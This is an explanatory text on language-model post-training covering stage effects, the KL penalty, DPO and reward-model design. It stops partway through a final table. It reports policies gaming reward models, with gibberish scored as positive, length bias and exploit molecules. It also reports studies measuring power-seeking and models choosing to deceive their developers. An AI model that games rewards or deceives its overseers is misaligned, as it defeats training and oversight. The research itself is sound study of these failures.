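Developers have kept the 2022 order and added a step. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model typically goes through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result. The effects of these stages are hard to separate in commercial models, partly because developers typically alternate between training and testing until a model meets their specifications, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Much of the best evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version of the model after every stage.

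Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much each post-training stage narrowed the range of answers from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
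|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The preference stage here used direct preference optimization (DPO). Most of the narrowing came from imitation, and there was more of it when the examples came from only two teacher models, as they did for Think. Some narrowing is desirable because it removes wrong answers. All the models, including the pretrained one, reached at least one correct answer in 16 tries on 94–97% of school mathematics problems. But a single answer from the pretrained model was right only 56% of the time, against 93% for Think. On these easy problems, the pretrained model could already find correct answers, and the later stages made it do so reliably.

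Imitation also seems to set many of the opinions that a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two sets of example conversations and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on real chats with GPT-3.5 raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when it trained on a different dataset. Training on a standard set of preferences afterwards changed these positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although PPO raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 20 points. The effect was weak mainly because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built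 pairs with clearly different values, preference training did change the model's positions.

Preference training can give a model a bias that supervised fine-tuning did not. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) measures which outcome models predict when a user flips a coin to decide between asking for a harmless task and a harmful one. Pretrained models mostly treated the coin as fair. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct still did so after supervised fine-tuning, but its predictions moved sharply toward the harmless task after DPO. The Think version went through the same stages without developing this bias. Its preference data compared the quality of reasoning, while the Instruct data compared chat answers, so the content of the comparisons probably mattered more than the training method.

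Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can also change behavior in ways that comparing only the first and last models would not reveal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured behavior that some theorists expect from any sufficiently capable goal-directed agent, such as seeking power or resources. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, this behavior increased early in reinforcement learning, then fell below the level measured after supervised fine-tuning.

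Pretraining text can have a larger effect than any of this suggests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the pretraining text about AI. They then tested each model on scenarios with two options, one of which was a misaligned action such as deceiving its developers. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the data, cut this to 9%. After both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the second 9%. The safety examples in these later stages mostly concerned misuse by people, so a better-targeted dataset might have closed more of the gap. The test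 was also multiple-choice, which is a rough guide to what a model would do.

Much of the judgment that RLHF collects from people may already be in the pretrained model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained a reward model entirely on preference labels generated by a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant trained with that reward model matched, on average, one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

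Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation for such results in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to write as many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. As evidence, they cite research showing that the internal direction separating assistant-like characters from others exists before post-training. They work at Anthropic, which builds such assistants, and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the idea explains. Nguyen's results complicate the explanation because the preference for harmless tasks affected the model's predictions about the user as well as the assistant's replies.

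## The KL penalty: staying close to the starting model

A policy that begins as a pretrained language model can lose its ability to write readable text during reinforcement learning, which adjusts the whole network to raise the reward model's score. A high score doesn't guarantee that the text is still readable. From 2019 on, the language experiments therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted from a fixed copy of its starting model. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

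### What the games had instead

The Atari system had no penalty for moving away from its starting model, because its policy started as a random network and had no earlier skill to protect. Christiano and colleagues used only an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. Its weight was 0.01 on Atari and on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. Mathematically, this bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model picks every action with equal probability. That reference is harmless for a joystick with 18 positions, but in a language model it would generate strings of random tokens.

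TRPO, the algorithm used for the robot tasks, also uses KL divergence, but it limits how far each update can move the policy from where it was just before that update. Thousands of small updates can still take the policy far from where it started. The penalty in the language experiments always measures the distance from the same fixed model.

### Melodies and chatbots

The KL penalty came to language models from work on music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to stretches that repeated the same note too often. They wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key, but didn't trust the rules to define good music, so they also penalized the policy for diverging from a frozen copy of the trained network.

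Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and listeners found the new melodies more pleasing than the original network's. A version trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen network gave that version's notes an average probability of about 1 in 38, and there were 38 possible actions, so by that measure the version was playing at random.

The same paper also shows that a KL penalty does little against exploits that are likely under the starting model. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules and learned to exploit the reward with long chains of carbon atoms. Carbon is very common in real molecules, so the frozen network gave it a high probability, and the researchers had to add separate penalties by hand.

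*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The reward came mostly from signs in the users' replies, such as positive sentiment or laughter, with a smaller reward for asking questions. The chatbots learned only from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question and used the maximum of 30 tokens in every turn, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?" With it, the bot wrote plausible sentences that became more polite and cheerful.

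Crowd workers rated the bots on five qualities, each out of 7. The bots with the penalty totaled 14.0 to 14.7 points, and those without it 10.6 to 11.9. The penalized bots drew better reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but their quality ratings were no higher, so in this experiment the penalty mainly kept training from making the bots worse.

### The modified reward

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers and combined it with a reward model trained on human choices. Write ρ for the fixed starting model and π for the policy. The policy trains on

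*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*))

where *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would write a certain response with probability 0.1 and the policy now writes it with probability 0.4. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.139 points. If the policy has become less likely to write a response, the logarithm is negative and the response earns a small bonus.

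The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, KL(π, ρ), measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two models are identical. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are typically about 22,000 (exp(10)) times as likely under the policy as under the starting model.

KL divergence is large when the policy often writes something the starting model would almost never write, but small when the policy drops things the starting model often wrote. A policy could stop giving answers that made up half of the starting model's probability, keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, and have a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

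### The best policy under the penalty

For a given reward and β, one can write down exactly which policy is best:

*q*(*y* | *x*) = ρ(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of ρ(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible responses.

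The proof takes three steps. First, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives *r* = β log(*q*/ρ) + β log *Z*. Second, put this into the modified reward. The ρ terms cancel, leaving

*R* = β log *Z* − β log(π/*q*)

The third step is to average over the policy's responses, which gives β log *Z* − β KL(π, *q*). The policy does not affect the first term, and the second is largest when the divergence from *q* is zero, which happens only when π equals *q*.

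Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 1.98, gives the third row of the table.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL in nats |
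|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.1 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |

With a strong penalty the policy stays close to the starting model, and with a weak one it nearly always gives the highest-scoring response. If β is the weight on the penalty, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25.

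Real training only approximates this policy, because nobody can list every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a small GPT-2 with a known reward. They sampled many continuations from the starting model and reweighted them by exp(*r*/β) to estimate the highest reward available at each level of KL. After the usual 2 million continuations, the trained policies were clearly below this limit, though much longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only when the KL is small, because the starting model rarely produces the continuations that are likely under a distant policy.

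### Coherence, variety and a reliable reward model

The penalty keeps text coherent. The 2019 labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text grammatical and on topic. They also published samples from policies trained without the penalty, with the Amazon-review program supplying the reward. One policy continued three unrelated story excerpts with the same text, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The program rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive.

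They then tried the Atari system's remedy, an entropy bonus. The samples now varied, but they were still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly") and scored just as high. This is good evidence that an entropy bonus can't replace a language model as the reference, though it comes from one artificial reward.

The penalty also preserves variety. Jaques and colleagues split it into two parts, since −β log(π/ρ) equals β log ρ − β log π. The first part rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability, and the second is the entropy bonus from the games. In the example above with β = 1, the first part alone would give A, B and C total scores of −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30, and the best policy would answer C every time. The entropy part spreads the probability across all three. This protection is fairly weak when β is small, as the lopsided penalty for dropping answers suggests.

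Finally, the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the text the reward model was trained on. That training used human judgments of responses mostly from the starting model or similar models, so the reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues give this and the entropy effect as their two reasons for the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising but quality falls as the policy moves further from the starting model.

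### Setting the strength

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β for summaries, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks they fixed the divergence instead, because training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. They set a target of 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text, and a simple controller adjusted β during training:

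*e* = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × *e*)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15, the relative error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per step, which would double it in 35 steps. When the KL is below the target, β falls, so the policy can move further from the starting model.

InstructGPT used a constant β of 0.02, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the penalty as applying at each token. The total is the same as in the formula for whole responses, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the starting model gave it 0.25, the penalty for that token is 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. Applying the penalty at each token lets PPO assign it to the parts of the response where the policy drifted.

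The reference model changed along with the starting policy. From 2020 on, the reference model had already been trained on human-written examples, so the penalty kept the policy close to good demonstrations instead of general web text.

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with a range of penalty strengths and had labelers rate them. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. This is a weak penalty by the standards of the three-response example. At β = 0.02, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty on 50 nats of drift and would lead the ideal policy to multiply a response's odds by about 5 × 10²¹. Training presumably stops long before the policy gets that far, so the length of training also limits the drift.

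Reinforcement learning had lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension. To recover them, the researchers raised the penalty coefficient β on their smallest model to as much as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and the scores did not fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, which came from customers and rarely looked like test questions. Mixing pretraining updates into reinforcement learning worked better.

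### The sign-flip bug

An accident in the 2019 project separated the effects of the two parts of the modified reward. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They note that this alone would usually produce incoherent text. If the whole modified reward changes sign, the penalty for drifting becomes a bonus, and the best policy writes the text to which the starting model assigns the lowest probability.

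But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals canceled for the penalty, so it still kept the policy close to natural language, while the reward model's score stayed reversed. Training therefore favored fluent English that the reward model scored as low as possible. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only after training had finished.

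In the three-response example, reversing the rewards while keeping the penalty at β = 0.25 would make the policy answer A, the worst response, more than 99% of the time. The penalty keeps the language fluent whether the reward favors good or bad responses, so a policy trained on a reversed reward can do more harm than one that produces gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler halt a training run that was going wrong, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

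### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy also led to a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the version solved for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(*q*(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities determine that reward, except for the term with *Z*, which nobody can compute because it sums over every possible response. *Z* cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, because it is the same for both responses. In the example with β = 1, the probability of response C rose from 0.1 to 0.37 and that of A fell from 0.7 to 0.35. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.32 for C and −0.68 for A, and the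 gap between them is 2.0, which equals the difference between the rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues put this gap into the usual loss for training a reward model. For a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / ρ(*y*₊ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / ρ(*y*₋ | *x*)))

The policy now takes the place of the reward model. Suppose a person prefers C to A. Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the person chooses C is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the policy's probability of C from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers that of A from 0.7 to 0.6, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.15. With β = 1, the predicted chance rises to 70% and the loss falls to 0.36.

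As with an ordinary reward model, a comparison changes the model more when the model gets it more wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one could make the model degenerate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs the policy and the fixed reference model but no reward model or value function. The policy doesn't generate text during training. Instead, it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, as in supervised learning. In its developers' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

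### Where DPO matches PPO and where it trails

DPO learns only from responses already in its dataset. Under PPO, the policy keeps writing new responses and the reward model scores them, so training can correct problems that appear along the way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* predicts that DPO will do worse when the comparisons cover too little of what the model writes. It reports a test on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and judged the rest ties.

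*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reviews two larger studies that seem to disagree. Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO could match PPO with high-quality preference data. In Ivison's study, better data improved results by 8%, and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The review estimates that PPO costs four to eight times as much to train as DPO and recommends it mainly when the preference data covers little of the task.

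*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives a less flattering picture of both. It scored small models on eight kinds of task, including math, coding and writing:

| Model | Before | PPO | DPO | GRPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.70 | 4.69 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.45 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 2.12 |

PPO scored higher on one model and DPO on the other, but neither changed the score much from where it began, so the table doesn't show which method is better. The last two columns cover SimPO and ORPO, which are related to DPO but drop the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that SimPO consistently beats DPO, but although SimPO had the best score on Llama, it had the worst on SmolLM. ORPO collapsed on Llama. This single collapse may be due to poor settings, but it suggests that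 removing the reference model carries some risk.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the two methods share a goal only if the best policy under RLHF is more likely to write the responses that people prefer. They argue that this condition often fails in practice. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so its loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response. In the example above, after training had cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.36, the policy still wrote A three times as often as C, although the person preferred C.

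Part of this problem comes from the penalty itself. At β = 4 in the first table, even the ideal policy writes A about four times as often as C, because the starting model favored A so heavily. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that the policy must favor what people preferred.

### The penalty in current training

Much published work from 2026 still uses a KL penalty, including work on reasoning, where the reward usually comes from a program that checks the answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls the penalty a key ingredient. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) and *iGRPO* (2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, include it in their training objectives.

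InstructGPT included the KL penalty in the reward, so PPO could penalize an early token for drift later in the response. The original GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss separately for each token, which penalizes each token only for its own drift. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* criticizes this and also penalizes each token for the divergence that follows it.

*iGRPO* also replaces the logarithm for each token with ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1. The two have the same average, but the new expression is never negative. If the policy has lowered a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the plain logarithm gives a bonus of 0.69, while the new expression gives a penalty of 0.31.

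Other methods use the penalty only temporarily or not at all. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) reduces its weight to zero over the course of training, so that it steadies only the early updates. DAPO, the GRPO variant that VAPO outperformed, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. This makes sense when a program checks the answers, because one of the main reasons for the penalty is to stop the model from exploiting a learned reward model, and here there isn't one. The other reasons, coherence and variety, still apply. These are published methods, and the largest companies may train their own models differently.

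## Reward models built on language models

The KL penalty keeps the policy's text close to text that the reward model can score fairly reliably. That reliability depends on how researchers build the reward model. For the Atari games, they trained a small network from random parameters. From 2019 on, they copied a pretrained language model and replaced its last layer.

### Small networks trained from scratch

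For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used a reward model with two layers of 64 units each. They noted that a simpler model would have worked, because every true reward in these tasks was a second-degree polynomial of the inputs. They chose a network so that the same design would also work for behaviors like the backflip, for which nobody has such a formula.

The Atari reward model passed the screen images through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each, then through a layer of 64 units. That design has very roughly 65,000 to 215,000 parameters, depending on how the network treats the edges of the image. The 2019 reward model for text had 774 million parameters.

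The Atari network had to learn both what was on the screen and what people liked from a few thousand pairs of clips. A network can easily memorize so few examples, so the researchers held out part of the data and compared the loss on it with the training loss. They strengthened a penalty on large weights when the held-out loss rose more than 50% above the training loss, and relaxed it when the gap fell below 10%. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same network in 2018, also added noise to the images and a penalty on large predicted rewards. They tried initializing the network with layers trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, but this helped only slightly and in only a few games.

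The reward models' fit to the synthetic oracle's labels varied by game. Even a perfect model has some loss, because each tie adds at least log 2, or 0.69. If half the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.35. In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss came fairly close to this minimum. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the oracle often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more. The reward model missed those differences but learned that crashes are bad, which was enough to train the agent.

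Comparisons taught the network little about the size of rewards. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and both comparisons produce the same label. Ibarz and colleagues give this as one reason agents in the submarine game Seaquest never learned to surface. The labels didn't show how much more surfacing with rescued divers was worth than continuing to shoot.

### Three reward models and the choice of clips

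The 2017 system trained each of its three reward models on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the full set. Such a sample repeats some comparisons and leaves out about 37% (1/e), which matches the share that the researchers held out to check each model.

The system asked about the pairs where the three models disagreed most about the chance that a person would prefer the left clip. Suppose the models predict 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair, and 55%, 50% and 45% for another, so that both average 50%. At least one model must be badly wrong about the first pair, and the answer will help to correct it. All three models rate the clips in the second pair about equally good, so the answer will change them little.

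Christiano and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system. One version kept the three models but chose pairs at random, and another used a single model and random pairs. The tests used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, with five runs per robot task and three per game. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement made the agents worse. They called their method a crude approximation and wrote that it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be before asking. They did not explain why choosing by disagreement sometimes hurt. Perhaps it partly picks out unusual clips, and answers about those don't help much with the clips an agent usually produces.

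Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble in 2018 because it did no better than choosing clips at random and slowed down updates to the reward model, though they still thought uncertainty would be the ideal basis for choosing. The published descriptions of the three language experiments include no selection by uncertainty either. Ziegler and colleagues listed it as future work, noting that the reward model learns by ordinary supervised learning, so any existing technique for choosing what to label would apply.

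In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained 3 to 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds, because the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer both affected accuracy. They kept only the copy that did best on held-out comparisons.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After the last one, each token has a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list is 1,280 numbers long. An output layer then converts it into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next. Building a reward model changes only this final step:

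1. Copy the language model with all its parameters.
2. Remove the output layer, which has about 64 million weights, and put in a new one that produces a single number. The new layer needs only 1,280 weights, which start at random values.
3. Feed in the prompt followed by the response, and take the number at the end as the score.
4. Train the whole network, old parameters and new, on responses that people have compared, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

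To judge summaries, a network has to detect when one names the wrong person. It learns much of this ability in pretraining, so it only needs the labels to learn what people prefer. But 60,000 labels are few for 774 million parameters, so Ziegler and colleagues trained on each label only once, at a low learning rate.

The reward models in the three language experiments started as copies of different models. In 2019, the reward model started from the same language model as the policy, before any reinforcement learning, and went back to that starting point each time it was retrained. In 2020, it started from the supervised summarizer. For 2022, the main text of Ouyang and colleagues' paper gives the SFT model as the starting point, but their appendix explains that the final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of questions and answers, largely for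 historical reasons. They report that starting from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model gave similar results, but they give no figures. If this is right, the choice of language model matters little, though starting from one still matters a great deal.

### Why the reward model and the policy stayed separate

The policy and the reward model have to interpret the same screens or text, so training two separate networks seems to duplicate work. Ibarz and colleagues tried having them share layers, and also tried copying weights from the policy to the reward model, but both methods made training unstable.

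Ziegler and colleagues had further reasons to try sharing one language model network between the policy and the reward model. The shared network would have to process each text only once. Reinforcement learning might also improve the reward model as a side effect, and a reward model that improved along with the policy might be harder to exploit.

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share one network between the reward model and the policy, but gave up because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy. If a shared network goes through the labels once, the policy's training overwhelms what it learned from them, and if it goes through them many times, it overfits. They hoped that later work would solve this.

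### How accuracy grows with labels and model size

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the summary the labeler had chosen, so guessing would give 50%. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8.

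At these rates, it takes about three times as many labels to match one doubling of the model's size. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11. Labeling the training set also took thousands of hours. Leaving out comparisons in which the labeler had little confidence lowered accuracy, and leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

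Accuracy can't keep rising at this rate because labelers disagree with each other. Two labelers who judged the same pair in the training data agreed 72% of the time. The table shows how often a labeler's choice matched the choice of another labeler, each reward model, and ROUGE, the word-overlap metric. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model.

| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | ROUGE |
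|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeler's choice as well as a second labeler did, within the margin of error. But on summaries from the small supervised model, the majority choice of at least three labelers matched the researchers' own choice 84% of the time, compared with 78% for both the reward model and a single labeler.

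Human labelers, reward models and automatic metrics all predicted human preferences less accurately on summaries from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and ROUGE fell to chance. This was presumably because the two summaries being compared were closer in quality. A reward model therefore becomes less informative as the policy improves.

### What the summarization reward models learned

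Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward models only on Reddit posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, and then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that the larger model had learned what people want from summaries in general, not just from summaries of Reddit posts.

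In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The smaller reward model gave it the higher score 79.4% of the time, and the larger one 82.8%. A further test swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most of the words unchanged and so would barely affect ROUGE. The smaller model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one 97.2%.

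The reward model misjudged some summaries. In one post, a friend smashes the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. When a labeler corrected the end of the summary from "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone," the reward fell by 0.64, which means the model predicted that about two thirds of people would prefer the version with the mistake.

The models also had a bias toward length. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model and people agreed almost exactly. (An appendix gives 89.2% and 88.6%, though its figures differ slightly from those in the main text.)

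Tests on a few artificial summaries exposed other quirks. The larger model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Another test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually ask for advice. Adding a pointless "What should I do?" to the end of the reference summaries raised the smaller model's score about two times in three. It had probably learned that good summaries end this way, since so many of the training posts asked for advice. The larger model made this mistake only a quarter of the time.

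### One reward model for policies of every size

In 2020, the policy and the reward model were the same size. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a single 6-billion-parameter reward model.

A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which was a particular problem because the value function in PPO starts as a copy of the reward model. Using networks of that size for both would also have greatly increased the computation required. The 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates, and in preliminary experiments they produced policies that were just as good.

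So a reward model could usefully train a policy 29 times its size. This fits the old argument that judging takes less skill than doing, although the researchers published no details of the comparison. As with Enduro, a better fit to the labels did not make the reward model more useful.

The reward model might have learned the tastes of particular labelers. To test this, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with one another (72.6%), and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all the groups came from the same team of about 40 contractors, who had passed the same screening test. The result therefore shows that the reward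 model can predict the choices of similar new labelers, but not whether it can predict those of the general public.

The researchers also used the reward model for evaluation. They chose the final SFT model by its reward score, which predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did. To make the comparisons with plain GPT-3 fair, two of them each spent an hour looking for a prompt prefix that would make it follow instructions, and the team used the one with the highest reward score.

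### Reward models that write out their judgments

The reward models of 2019 to 2022 return a number without explanation. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and writes its judgment as text, often after reasoning. This reverses the change that Ziegler and colleagues made. In a simple version, the developer asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In RM-R1, which *RubricBench* (2026) cites, the model reasons about two responses before it picks one.

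Developers can still use human comparisons to train a reward model that writes out its judgments, rewarding it when its verdict matches the person's choice. Such a model needs more computation than the older kind because it writes a passage of text for each judgment, while the older kind does a single calculation.

Many recent systems give the model a rubric, a written list of criteria for one task. For a medical question, the rubric might give credit for naming the right dose, warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, and advising the user to see a doctor. The model checks each criterion, and the credits add up to the reward. Unlike a comparison, a rubric can show that both responses are bad.

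According to *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), early reasoning models learned from simple programs that checked whether an answer was correct and properly formatted. Such programs work only where somebody can verify the answer, and they sometimes reject correct ones, so developers turned to models as judges for harder material. The same paper notes that people have written most of the rubrics so far. Some were specialists, such as the physicians who wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench. But *OpenRubrics* and *RubricHub*, both cited in *Open Rubric System* (2026), generate rubrics automatically.

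*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows how far human involvement can be reduced. The researchers found that medium-sized models often failed to follow a complicated rubric, so they trained one to grade with it before using it as a reward model. Several of the strongest available models graded each response against the rubric, and the researchers kept the median credit for each criterion. If three graders give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, so the outlying grade doesn't change the result.

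The reward model then learned to reproduce these grades through reinforcement learning. It earned one reward for output in the correct format and another equal to its average accuracy over the criteria, so getting four out of five right earned 0.8. No person made comparisons at this stage, although the grading models had presumably learned from human feedback.

This training checks only the final grades, because no program can check the written reasoning. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for supervising the evaluation process as well. A model trained only on grades could reach the right grade for a bad reason and then fail on responses that differ from those it trained on.

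Language models have also replaced people in making some of the comparisons used to train reward models. The reward model trained on labels from a pretrained Claude model, for instance, used the ordinary design and no human labels. Skywork-Reward-V2, also cited in *Open Rubric System*, uses both people and AI to select its preference data.

| Kind of reward | What it returns | Where the judgments come from |
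|---|---|---|
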